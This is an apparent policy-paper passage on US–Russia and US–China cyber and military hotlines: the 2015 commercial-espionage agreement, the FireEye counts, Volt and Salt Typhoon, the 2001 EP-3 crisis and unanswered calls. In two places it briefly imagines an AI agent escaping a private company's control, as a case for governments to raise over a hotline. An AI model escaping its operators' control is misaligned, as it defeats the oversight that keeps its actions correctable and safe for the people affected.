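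PIR Center, whose account is generally sympathetic to Moscow, contradicts the last point. It reports that after the invasion the United States said there could be no business as usual and suspended existing cooperation, including the cyber consultations. American officials have said less in public about the break. Nathaniel Fick, then the State Department's cyber ambassador, later said that the two countries still kept in contact on cybersecurity and that channels mattered "when things are hard", according to Digital Watch's *US diplomat*. The two accounts are compatible if Washington left the expert group but kept another channel open.

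The fate of the 2013 links is less clear. Khramov held one of the posts at the Russian end of the voice line, or at least one with the same title, so a complaint from that office that "the communication channel" had closed carries some weight. In December 2025, however, Khramov made a narrower complaint, reported in TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia's Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*, that the White House had left a working group of the two security councils. Interfax (2025) reported that Khramov offered to resume cooperation under the 1999 treaty if Washington wanted it.

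In February 2026, the American military announced an agreement to restore senior contacts with its Russian counterpart (U.S. European Command, *The U.S. and Russian Federation agreed to reestablish high level military-to-military dialogue*, 2026). By May, Russia had suspended talks on strategic stability and nuclear arms control (Aris, *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US*, 2026). Ryabkov nonetheless said in June that the hotlines between the two capitals still worked (Life.ru, *Горячие линии работают*, 2026). In September, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that the two countries' intelligence services were also still in contact, which she described as a way to prevent escalation (Govorit Moskva, *Мария Захарова подтвердила наличие контактов России и США по линии спецслужб*).

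The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers may be among the lines Ryabkov meant. Neither government appears to have said publicly whether the centers still accept cyber inquiries or who would answer the voice line.

### Other pairs of rivals

Few other rivals have a known line for cyber incidents. Russia and NATO have a general emergency channel. Alexander Grushko, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said in October 2026 that they used it when necessary (Ramazanov (2026), in *В МИД рассказали о канале экстренной связи между Россией и НАТО*). They could presumably also use it to ask about a cyberattack.

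Russia has put more effort into agreements with states it considers friendly. In 2022 it signed separate agreements with Armenia and Azerbaijan, which are bitter rivals of each other, and in 2023 it signed one with Zimbabwe. The agreement with Zimbabwe gives the two governments' agencies a legal basis for handling computer incidents together.

The agreement that Russia and China signed in May 2015 is more relevant, because each has good reason to spy on the other. The two governments promised not to carry out computer attacks against each other, and newspapers called the agreement a non-aggression pact. It also provides for the responsible agencies to contact each other and share information about threats. But it treats some kinds of published information as a threat too, which serves both governments' aim of having states control their own parts of the internet. Neither government is known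 to have used the agreement to question the other about an intrusion.

China has also reached understandings with three American allies: Britain in October 2015, Australia in April 2017 and Canada in June 2017. In each, the governments promised not to engage in commercial cyber espionage, meaning hacking to steal trade secrets for companies' benefit. China had made the same promise to the United States in September 2015, in an agreement that included a hotline. The later understandings relied mainly on periodic meetings of senior officials, which are poorly suited to emergencies. In December 2018 all three allies joined the United States in publicly blaming hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security for a campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems.

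India and Pakistan have no known cyber line, but they have several other lines, including one between their foreign ministries and one between their directors of military operations, who used it in May 2025 to arrange an end to four days of fighting. If a power grid failed during the next crisis, one country would probably ask the other about it through officers who normally discuss shelling across the border. Israel and Iran have no known cyber line and no diplomatic relations.

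### When the sender already knows who did it

A government that has correctly identified its attacker has less to ask over a hotline. It can still send a warning, but the recipient has no reason to confess and little to lose by denying the attack, so the reply is a poor test of whether the warning worked. Moscow could have denied everything in October 2016 and quietly called off its hackers. The GRU was still sending malware to Florida days before the vote, which is stronger evidence that the warning failed.

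The ransomware talks were more useful because the Americans knew the culprits and could send evidence against particular people. The suspects were private criminals, so Russia could arrest them without admitting to anything. This suggests that a line helps most when the recipient can act without incriminating itself, whether or not the sender already knows who is responsible. An incident in which an AI agent escaped a private company's control would probably meet that condition. Still, the arrests are a single case, and Russia may have made them partly to win goodwill while its troops were gathering near Ukraine.

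Russia disputes that the United States knows as much about the sources of cyberattacks as it claims. In NAMIB's *Interview by Acting Director of the Department of International Information Security* (2022), Artur Lyukmanov of the Russian Foreign Ministry accused the United States of attributing cyberattacks for political reasons, and wanted governments and their specialist agencies to investigate incidents directly. Putin had earlier complained in Geneva that Russia answered every American request about cyber incidents while the United States ignored all of Russia's.

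Joint investigation would be valuable when neither side knows what happened, but when the victim suspects the other government, it means showing the suspect how the victim detected the operation. Washington took a small step in that direction in 2016 by sending Moscow technical details, and Moscow replied that it was a victim too. American prosecutors later charged GRU officers over the probing of election websites. After that, an American official would need a good reason to send Moscow more evidence about a Russian state operation.

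## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial espionage and its erosion

The lines between Washington and Moscow let each government ask about a cyber incident or warn the other to stop. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping went further on September 25, 2015, when they announced in Washington that neither government would hack the other's companies for commercial gain, and that a hotline and regular meetings of ministers would deal with complaints. Obama called the agreement, which was not a treaty, a "common understanding" at their joint press conference, according to The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015).

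### What each side promised

Under the agreement's central clause, which appears in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The ban covers trade secrets and other confidential business information, but only if the thief acts "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Three further promises were meant to make the ban work.

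| Promise | What the governments agreed to | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| No commercial cyber espionage | Neither conduct it nor knowingly support it | Who decides what the thief intended |
| Answers to requests | Give timely responses, investigate, collect evidence and curb malicious activity coming from their own territory | Any deadline; each country's own law comes first |
| Ministerial dialogue | Meet by the end of 2015 and twice a year after that, to review how quick and how good the responses were | Whether anyone outside would see the results |
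| Hotline | Take up problems that arise with those requests | Its scope and procedures, which officials still had to write |

The hotline was for "escalation", meaning passing a problem up to a superior. If the FBI had asked the Chinese police for a server's records and heard nothing for a month, a senior American official could use the line to ask why. It wasn't designed for emergencies such as a blackout in Shanghai or Chicago. The two countries had other lines for military emergencies.

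Item 48 of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) matches the American text on all four promises. An earlier item, on trade, is broader but weaker. Under it, states "should not", rather than "will not", misappropriate intellectual property for commercial advantage by any means, with or without a computer.

The agreement left both governments free to spy on each other. A few months before the summit, Washington had disclosed that hackers had taken the records of more than 20 million people from the federal Office of Personnel Management. CyberScoop's *U.S. moves ahead on anti-cybercrime cooperation with Chinese* notes that the agreement excluded thefts of this kind. It also did not cover pre-positioning in power grids or ports. Another gap, according to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, a 2018 brief for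 the Council on Foreign Relations, is that a government can claim that hackers who steal from a defence contractor, or from a maker of goods with civilian and military uses, are serving national security.

Obama maintained that the United States did not spy for commercial gain, so by the American account only China had to change its behaviour to comply with the ban.

### Why Beijing agreed

Thomas Donilon, then Obama's national security adviser, complained publicly in early 2013 of Chinese intrusions "on an unprecedented scale". That February, the security firm Mandiant traced years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Obama planned to confront Xi about the theft at a summit in California in June, but Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance appeared at almost the same time, allowing Chinese officials to call the complaint hypocritical.

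Washington then turned from complaints to penalties. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five PLA officers for stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) describes this as the first time the United States had charged another government's personnel with crimes of this type. China responded by walking out of a bilateral working group on cyber issues, according to Beijing Review. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking, and by late summer newspapers were reporting that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. On September 16, nine days before the announcement, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015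 State Visit*.

Xi was about to make his first state visit to Washington, and sanctions would have spoiled it. The visit's outcome list shows what else was at stake, including progress on an investment treaty and a Chinese order for 300 Boeing aircraft. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate.

Xi may also have had domestic reasons for the agreement. Since taking power in late 2012, he had been punishing officials and officers who used state resources for personal ends, and was reorganising the armed forces so that cyber units would concentrate on preparing for war. Military hackers who stole designs for a favoured company were at odds with both efforts. If these concerns influenced him, Xi gave up something the party leadership already wanted to bring under control, and got an undisturbed state visit in return. In *Top Five Cyber Policy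 Developments 2015 United States China Cyber Agreement*, the Council on Foreign Relations asked at the time whether the deal was a breakthrough or a tactical manoeuvre to avoid sanctions, though it could have been both.

### A hotline that began with temporary email addresses

The *Joint Statement* by Attorney General Lynch and Secretary of Homeland Security Johnson, who would chair the dialogue for the United States, described the meetings as a way to ensure that both sides kept their commitments under the deal.

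The ministers first met in Washington on December 1, 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) lists participants from China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), and from the American intelligence agencies, so both delegations included services that break into foreign computers themselves. The two sides agreed on guidelines for what a request for help should contain and how soon the other side should reply, and reviewed progress on cases they had identified in September.

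The Diplomat's *China's Cyber Turn* (2015) reports that Chinese officials at that meeting also conceded that the OPM hack had come from China but said the state had not sponsored it. The article treats this as a remarkable admission, and it was more than Moscow offered in 2016. But Beijing could blame criminals without incriminating itself, and its answer did not settle whether Chinese intelligence now had the stolen files.

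The hotline took longer to set up. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016) reports that officials rehearsed their procedures in a tabletop exercise in April 2016, and that in June, nine months after the agreement, they settled the line's scope and planned to test it by September. The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016) quotes Suzanne Spaulding, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, who told reporters after the June meeting that the Americans were "very pleased to have temporary email addresses" and hoped for permanent ones.

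Ministers welcomed the hotline's launch in December 2016, more than fourteen months after the presidents promised it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) records that they also decided to "continue to use" it, so officials had presumably at least tested it. The ministers planned routine reviews of its use and a regular status report on shared criminal cases, but neither government appears to have published a review, a status report or an example of a call. They also recommended that the dialogue meet once a year, instead of twice a year as the presidents had promised.

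### What FireEye counted

By then the best-known evidence on whether the ban was working was a June 2016 study by FireEye, a private company, of 72 groups that it suspected of operating in China or otherwise supporting the Chinese state's interests. The study found 262 network compromises since early 2013, defined as successful remote entry into a victim's network. Of these, 182 affected American organisations, and the other 80 were spread over 25 countries, led by Britain, Japan and Canada.

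Segal and Laskai read the study's graph as showing that active compromises per month fell from about sixty in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, put the fall at 90 per cent in two years and concluded that China appeared to be keeping its word.

FireEye found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents met, which weakens the case for crediting the agreement. Activity dropped again just before Xi's visit, perhaps because someone in Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassing headlines. FireEye described the agreement as one point among changes that had been under way for years.

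The hacking also continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One installed a backdoor at an American healthcare organisation. Three others got into four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals for them. Another had been collecting files on navigation software at an American technology company and probably meant to send them out. FireEye listed ten such entries and did not report seeing business files leave the network after the deal in any of them. The intruders may have taken files without FireEye noticing, but for this period the study documents only access and preparation, not the theft that the presidents had banned.

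FireEye's data have limits, some of which the company acknowledged. The data came from its own investigations and the products its customers had installed, so coverage varied by region and missed intrusions that nobody detected. The monthly graph must also count a long intrusion again in every month it lasted, because sixty new break-ins a month would have reached the total of 262 by the summer of 2013. Part of the decline could therefore be due to companies removing intruders sooner.

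### Why did the hacking fall?

The agreement can't have started a decline that began more than a year before it. The indictments of May 2014 fit the timing much better. American officials said in late 2015 that the Chinese military had cut back its economic spying after the indictments, according to CyberCureMe's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say*, a reposted news story. Those officials worked for the government that had brought the charges, so they had a reason to credit the indictments, but they also had access to intelligence that FireEye lacked.

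Xi's reforms fit the timing of the decline nearly as well. Xi began the campaign against corruption in January 2013, took charge of a new party body for internet security in February 2014, and founded a military research centre for cyber intelligence that June. The largest change, which brought the PLA's cyber units together in a new Strategic Support Force, came on December 31, 2015. That was too late to have started the decline, though it might have helped sustain it.

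FireEye saw no coordinated shift across the groups, though a single order from the top should have changed many of them at about the same time. One group attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its tools. Another stopped breaking into American organisations and moved on to victims in Taiwan, India and Japan, but kept using American servers as a base. This is weaker evidence against the reform explanation than it looks, because FireEye thought its 72 groups included contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals as well as soldiers, and an army reorganisation would affect only some of them.

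The Russian security firm Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. Segal and Laskai report an increase in Southeast Asia. These increases look more like redirection than restraint. American pressure may have made American targets less attractive, or the reformed military may have told its hackers to concentrate on China's neighbours. FireEye's graph can't show which, because it combines American victims with all the others.

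Hackers moving to stealthier methods would produce the same graph even if China had shown no restraint. In one of the two explanations Segal and Laskai offer, Beijing never intended to stop commercial spying but shifted it from the PLA's rather noisy hackers to more skilled ones at the MSS, and the numbers dipped during the handover. One group in FireEye's study partly fits this pattern. After a report exposed one of its most used tools in late 2014, the group replaced many of its tools, in some cases with ones designed to avoid detection, but kept using some that were already exposed. FireEye could study only the groups it could still see, so the most careful hackers would be missing from its sample.

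FireEye credited a combination of Xi's reforms, American pressure and the public exposure of Chinese operations. It owned the firm that had exposed Unit 61398, so it had a stake in crediting exposure. Given the timing, the indictments and the reforms are the most likely causes of the fall, although an unknown share of it was probably never real. The agreement played a smaller part, giving officials in Beijing a reason to keep the number low for a while after it had fallen.

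### Accusations and tariffs, 2017 and 2018

In October 2017 the Trump administration and Beijing reaffirmed the 2015 commitments at a new forum, the Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue. Both sides said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) that they would "make full use of the established hotline mechanism" for urgent matters in significant incidents, which on paper was a broader purpose than following up on late replies. They hoped to hold a second dialogue in 2018, but it does not appear to have taken place.

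Less than two months later, the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, a maker of satellite navigation equipment. Several security companies were also reporting new Chinese intrusions at American businesses. In March 2018 Donald Trump signed a trade memorandum (Federal Register, 2018) that included a finding that China "conducts and supports unauthorized intrusions" into American companies' networks. The US Trade Representative's investigation that produced this finding became the main basis for tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, and later on $250 billion, according to Softpedia's *Chinese failed to fix unfair practices behind trade conflict* (2018).

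American officials gave differing accounts in 2018 of whether China was complying with the agreement. The trade office claimed in its spring report that China had violated it. In July the State Department said only that it was monitoring China's adherence and might pursue further dialogue (Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). On the same day James Lewis, a cyber policy expert at a Washington think tank, said that "most people think it's holding", although the trade war might break it (Mitchell (2018), in *CSIS' Lewis*). In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency, who had been the White House's cybersecurity coordinator until that spring, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, according to The Washington Times (2018).

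The trade office repeated its accusation that month, citing security firms' counts and recent indictments. Indictments are weaker evidence of a breach of the agreement than they seem, because prosecutors often charge people years after the hacking. In October 2018, they accused Chinese intelligence officers and their hackers of stealing aircraft engine designs, but the hacking they described had ended in May 2015, four months before the presidents met. The December 2018 charges over the campaign against companies that manage other firms' computers were stronger evidence, because that campaign had continued after the deal.

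IndustryWeek's *US Accuses China of Continuing IP Theft* reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, asked about the November findings, referred American officials to a recent white paper on China's firm protection of intellectual property. Beijing did not argue that its hacking was legitimate.

Segal and Laskai's second explanation for the return of commercial hacking is that China no longer gained anything by holding back. Washington was restricting Chinese investment, blocking Chinese telecommunications companies and imposing tariffs. The threat of penalties had helped to produce the agreement, so the agreement offered Beijing less once Washington had imposed many of them anyway.

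### Two Typhoons and a meeting in Geneva

The disputes of the 2020s were mostly about hacking that the 2015 ban did not cover. Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon are Microsoft's names for two hacking groups that the United States attributes to China.

Volt Typhoon got into American communications, energy, transport and water systems, among others. The hackers stayed inside part of the electric grid for 300 days in 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*. American officials concluded that they were pre-positioning themselves to cut off power or water if war broke out over Taiwan. Salt Typhoon entered the networks of several large telecommunications companies and obtained senior officials' calls and text messages. Washington considered Volt Typhoon an unacceptable provocation but saw Salt Typhoon as similar to spying that the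 United States does itself.

In December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, American and Chinese officials discussed both campaigns at a secret half-day meeting in Geneva. Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's cyber ambassador, led the American side, and Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's Foreign Ministry, made the key remarks, according to CPO Magazine. The public account comes from unnamed current and former American officials who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

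Wang indicated that the intrusions into infrastructure resulted from American military support for Taiwan. Neither he nor any colleague directly said that China was responsible, according to the Journal, as quoted in Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, but most of the Americans in the room took them as a tacit admission and a warning to stay out of a conflict over Taiwan.

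If the Americans understood Wang correctly, the meeting revealed China's motive for an operation that Beijing officially denies. No written exchange between the two governments is known to have done that. A diplomat can hint in person at something that no ministry would put in a formal reply. But the hint was useful to China partly as a threat, much as Kissinger had used the Moscow hotline to apply pressure in 1971, and nobody can check a hint afterwards. In January 2025 Wang also told Chinese state media that the two countries had similar worries about their critical infrastructure and should work out rules for coexisting in cyberspace (Global Times' *US urged to explore pathways for coexistence in cyberspace with China*). Wang added that China was willing to talk, whichever administration was in office, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China's top cyber diplomat pushes*.

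When the Journal published its story in April 2025, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called it "complete disinformation" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report*, 2025). Lin said China had repeatedly rejected the Volt Typhoon accusations and had given the Americans reports by Chinese agencies that, in China's view, exposed a smear by American intelligence. He then accused the United States of attacking China's critical infrastructure, authorising the Pentagon to conduct offensive cyber operations against other countries, and engaging in military cyber cooperation with Taiwan.

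Some of the ministry's charges are hard to dismiss. American military doctrine since 2018 has openly called for disrupting hackers at their source, and the documents Snowden leaked showed extensive American spying on China. The ministry gave no evidence for its charge about infrastructure, though the United States has published only part of its evidence on Volt Typhoon.

### Trade comes first

The threat of sanctions brought Meng to Washington in 2015, but ten years later economic pressure discouraged the United States from imposing them. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (December 2025), citing a Financial Times report from the week before, said the Trump administration had shelved planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon to prioritize its trade relations with Beijing. The hacking accusations continued. At about the same time, the Chinese embassy in Canada denied Chinese involvement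 in a malware campaign known as Brickstorm and accused the United States of hacking Chinese infrastructure, according to Inside Telecom's *In Cyber Wars, Beijing and Washington Both Claim to Be Victims*.

Neither government appears to have formally withdrawn from the 2015 agreement, but it is not publicly known whether the 2016 hotline is still staffed. In May 2026 Wang Lei, China's foreign ministry coordinator for cyber and digital affairs, returned to Geneva and urged governments to work through the United Nations and its new permanent body on cyber security (Wang (2026), in *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei*). That September the United States and China agreed on a separate channel for AI incidents.

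### What would count as a breach

To prove that a state broke the ban, an accuser has to show that somebody stole business information through a computer network, that the government did it or knowingly supported it, and that the purpose was to help companies compete. Investigators can often show the theft. The government's role is harder to prove because the same Chinese hacker may work for both a ministry and private clients. The charge against the Boyusec employees, as Segal and Laskai quote it, was that they hacked for "commercial advantage and private financial gain", which by itself would not implicate the state.

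The purpose of a theft is the hardest thing to establish. FireEye often saw hackers take data, such as navigation technology, that could serve military, security and economic ends equally well. It concluded that outsiders can't firmly classify such a theft without knowing how the thief used the data. Trump's 2018 memorandum has the same problem. It found that the intrusions supported China's "military modernization" as well as its economic development, and the 2015 text permits stealing for military modernization.

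One practical test of whether espionage is commercial would be to ask who benefits. If a stolen turbine design turns up in a Chinese manufacturer's catalogue, the commercial motive is fairly clear, and Segal and Laskai want sanctions to fall on companies that profit in this way. The test works less well when a state-owned company makes both airliners and bombers. Segal (2022), in *Hearing on China's Cyber Capabilities*, told a congressional commission that the US and Chinese governments still disagree about whether industrial espionage is legitimate. Because Beijing denies the hacking, it has never had to defend its view in public.

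Read strictly, the 2015 ban on commercial espionage does not cover Volt Typhoon, which stole nothing for companies, or Salt Typhoon, which hacked private companies to reach government secrets. Some of the hacking that American officials complained about in 2017 and 2018 probably violated the ban, though the public evidence of theft is stronger than the evidence of motive.

The promise to answer requests, by contrast, doesn't depend on motive or on who gave the orders. It covers any malicious cyber activity coming from a country's territory, and in December 2016 the ministers added that they intended to give timely help with incidents affecting critical infrastructure. Washington could have invoked that over Volt Typhoon, but it would have had to show its evidence to the government it suspected. The promise would also cover an AI agent that a private company had lost control of, if both governments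 were willing to call an accident "malicious". A state that ignored such a request would clearly be in breach. The ministers' status reports on their shared cases would show how often either state ignored requests, but both governments have kept those reports private.

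## US–China crisis lines and unanswered calls

Officials designed the 2015 cyber hotline to follow up on late replies, so in a sudden emergency the United States or China would more likely use their general-purpose channels.

| Arrangement | Agreed | Who uses it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | January 1998 | American forces in the Pacific and China's PLA, chiefly its navy | Regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air |
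| Leaders' line | April 1998 | The two presidents | A secure telephone link |
| Defense Telephone Link | February 2008 | Defence ministers and senior officers | Encrypted voice calls, and video since 2015 |

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) traces the leaders' line to talks that began after a 1996 confrontation over Taiwan. The line opened during President Clinton's visit to China (Arms Control Association). Clinton said it would make it easier to confer "at a moment's notice" (quoted in Pacific Forum, 2022).

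The Defense Telephone Link took years to negotiate. A Pentagon spokesman said it would help the two militaries "make contact quickly, clarify issues and avoid miscalculations" (Defense News, *China, U.S. To Create Hot Line*, 2009). In the first call, in April 2008, US Defense Secretary Robert Gates congratulated the Chinese defense minister on a recent promotion (Baker, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*, 2008).

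A later annex, published by the USC US-China Institute, sets out a voluntary procedure for arranging a call. The side requesting the call normally gives 48 hours' notice. In a crisis it can skip the notice, but it should still send a written proposal that names the callers and the reason. The other side should accept or refuse in writing within 24 hours, and may offer a different officer. The call should preferably take place within 48 hours of the proposal.

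### Eleven days in 2001

On April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter crashed, killing its pilot. The EP-3 made an emergency landing at a naval airfield on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Each government blamed the other's pilot.

The American embassy in Beijing called the Foreign Ministry at once, but nobody would take the call. Darryl Johnson, a State Department official, says in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) that the ministry received Ambassador Joseph Prueher at 7 p.m., about ten hours after the collision. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026), Prueher remembers an urgent summons at about nine. Pacific Forum says China answered no calls for 24 hours, which fits neither account. American officials first saw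 the crew around midnight on April 3, about 63 hours after the collision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). The two presidents did not use the leaders' line, set up three years earlier.

Much of the delay seems to have come from confusion. It was a Sunday, and Johnson later heard that most senior leaders had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. The Foreign Ministry apparently had no round-the-clock operations centre. Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, learned at a seminar years later that Beijing had received five conflicting reports from Hainan, including separate ones from the navy, the army, the party and the governor. Chinese participants told him they hadn't worked out what to do. The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026) reports that officials on Hainan told an American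 consular officer they had no telephone line to Beijing. A faster connection from Washington would have reached people who did not yet know what had happened.

Before President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America on April 4, he put Vice-President Hu Jintao in charge, according to a memoir by Tang Jiaxuan, then China's foreign minister (Tang (2009), in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*). So China's leaders could delegate, but in this case only to somebody near the very top. Johnson also thought that they had delegated nothing, so that talks virtually stopped when Jiang left and picked up when he returned around April 9. The dates don't support this, because the two sides settled the matter on April 11 and the Congressional Research Service gives Jiang's scheduled return as April 17.

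The two governments still communicated a good deal. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, exchanged letters with a Chinese vice premier, and Prueher used private contacts close to Jiang. Dennis Wilder's analysts at the CIA noticed that Chinese censors were deleting calls to attack American consulates, and took this as a sign that Beijing wanted to contain the dispute. When Jiang remarked in Chile that people who collide in the street normally say "excuse me", the analysts told President Bush that something short of a formal apology would be enough. The crisis ended with the *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* (Prueher, 2001), which said that the United States was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and the plane's landing without clearance.

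### The balloon and other refusals

China has been slow to answer or has refused to answer in several other confrontations. Freeman and McFarland list most of the cases below. The account of the 2009 delay comes from Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, in an Associated Press story that Fortune published as *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

| Date | Event | What happened to the call |
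|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | Jiang refused Clinton's call for several days |
| March 2009 | Chinese vessels surround an American surveillance ship | "It just rang"; officials talked some 24 hours later |
| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seizes an American underwater drone | The crew acknowledged American radio messages, then ignored them; the Defense Telephone Link seems to have stayed unused |
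| Autumn 2020 | The PLA fears an American attack | General Mark Milley got through |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could not reach their counterparts |
| February 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused Austin's call |

An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on February 4, 2023, after it had crossed the United States. Washington said it was spying, and Beijing said it was a civilian weather balloon. Within hours, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. Five days later, China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. President Biden also asked many times to speak to Xi Jinping but failed to reach him, according to Wilder. Austin spoke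 with a Chinese counterpart more than fourteen months after Wei refused the call (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*).

Austin placed the call after the shoot-down, when he could explain the American decision but the call could no longer change it. Milley, by contrast, called in 2020 about a possible American attack, after unofficial contacts had told the Pentagon that the PLA was worried about one. According to Ruhl, Milley reportedly told a Chinese general, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time". China may have taken the call because it wanted the information, though this is only one case.

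### Why Beijing does not pick up

The objection specialists mention most is that a hotline gives the United States a licence to take risks near China. Freeman and McFarland compare providing one to giving seatbelts to speeding drivers. Michael Green, who advised two American presidents on Asia, says China's military "has never been interested in these channels" and is wary of making provocative behaviour seem normal (The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*).

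Tang makes a similar case from the Chinese side in his memoir. He saw "a certain necessity" in the 2001 collision because American surveillance flights had been growing more frequent and coming closer, despite repeated Chinese protests. He told Prueher it was an error to treat the collision as purely technical, and demanded an end to the flights. If the flights are the problem, a line that helps both militaries recover quickly from a collision makes it easier for the Americans to keep flying. The United States resumed the flights after a couple of months, by Blair's account with fighters close by. But this objection can't explain every refusal, because the Belgrade bombing happened in Europe and the balloon was over the United States.

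Another reason is that few Chinese officials have the authority to say anything. Freeman and McFarland write that officials who spoke to a foreign government on their own initiative would risk accusations of foreign influence, so everyone waits for the top leaders to settle on a response, which can take days. David Sedney, who negotiated the Defense Telephone Link for the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that Chinese staff picked up for test calls and holiday greetings. For anything more sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened. Wilder quotes Chinese contacts as saying, "Our system does not allow for that kind of free play." This explains the slow replies of 2001 and 2009 well, but the 2023 refusal less well, because the defence ministry gave a political reason for it.

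In that case the silence was probably a signal. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, accused China of opening and closing channels to show pleasure or displeasure, and the ministry's remark about the "proper atmosphere" supports him. Beijing also shut down a range of dialogues after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In 2021 the two militaries were not talking regularly, and Chinese media complained that Austin had broken protocol by not asking to meet Wei, the minister of equal rank (Carnegie Endowment (2021)).

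Some Chinese scholars point to the balance of power instead. Freeman and McFarland summarise Hu Bo of Peking University as arguing that China is militarily weaker than the United States and so can't be as open in building crisis mechanisms. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that Beijing puts secrecy and the ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance.

American officials think a line matters most when relations are at their worst. Ratner told the Senate that the refusals were "really dangerous", and Lyle Morris, a former Pentagon official, worried that another collision like the one in 2001 would come at a time of much greater mistrust. Shane Osborn, the EP-3's pilot, perhaps makes the best case for this view. His crew reported that they had landed safely, so Washington knew within hours that they were alive. Osborn thinks that if they had died, Americans might have believed China had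 shot them down. Beijing's ten hours of silence would have been far more dangerous in that case.

### The officers who keep meeting

Meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement have a better record than the telephone lines. The meetings lapsed after December 2021 but resumed in Honolulu in 2024 (VOV World, *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety*). Officers met again in Qingdao that November (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024), the same month China's defence minister refused to meet Austin (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). They met again in November 2025, despite that year's trade war (DVIDS, 2025, *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army*), and in May 2026.

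After the May meeting, the Chinese navy said both sides had agreed that better communication could reduce miscalculation. In the same statement, it condemned actions against China's sovereignty "under the pretext of freedom of navigation and overflight" (Reuters, *Chinese and US militaries met in Hawaii, stressed communication, Chinese navy says*, 2026). The officers can evidently discuss safety without resolving whether the American patrols should be there. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues survive because they have regular dates, a narrow scope and practical value to both sides. They want to copy the model for AI.

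But a scheduled meeting doesn't show that anyone will answer the phone in an emergency. In 2001 the embassy's calls went unanswered despite the maritime agreement, which the Pentagon later suggested as a basis for discussing the collision.

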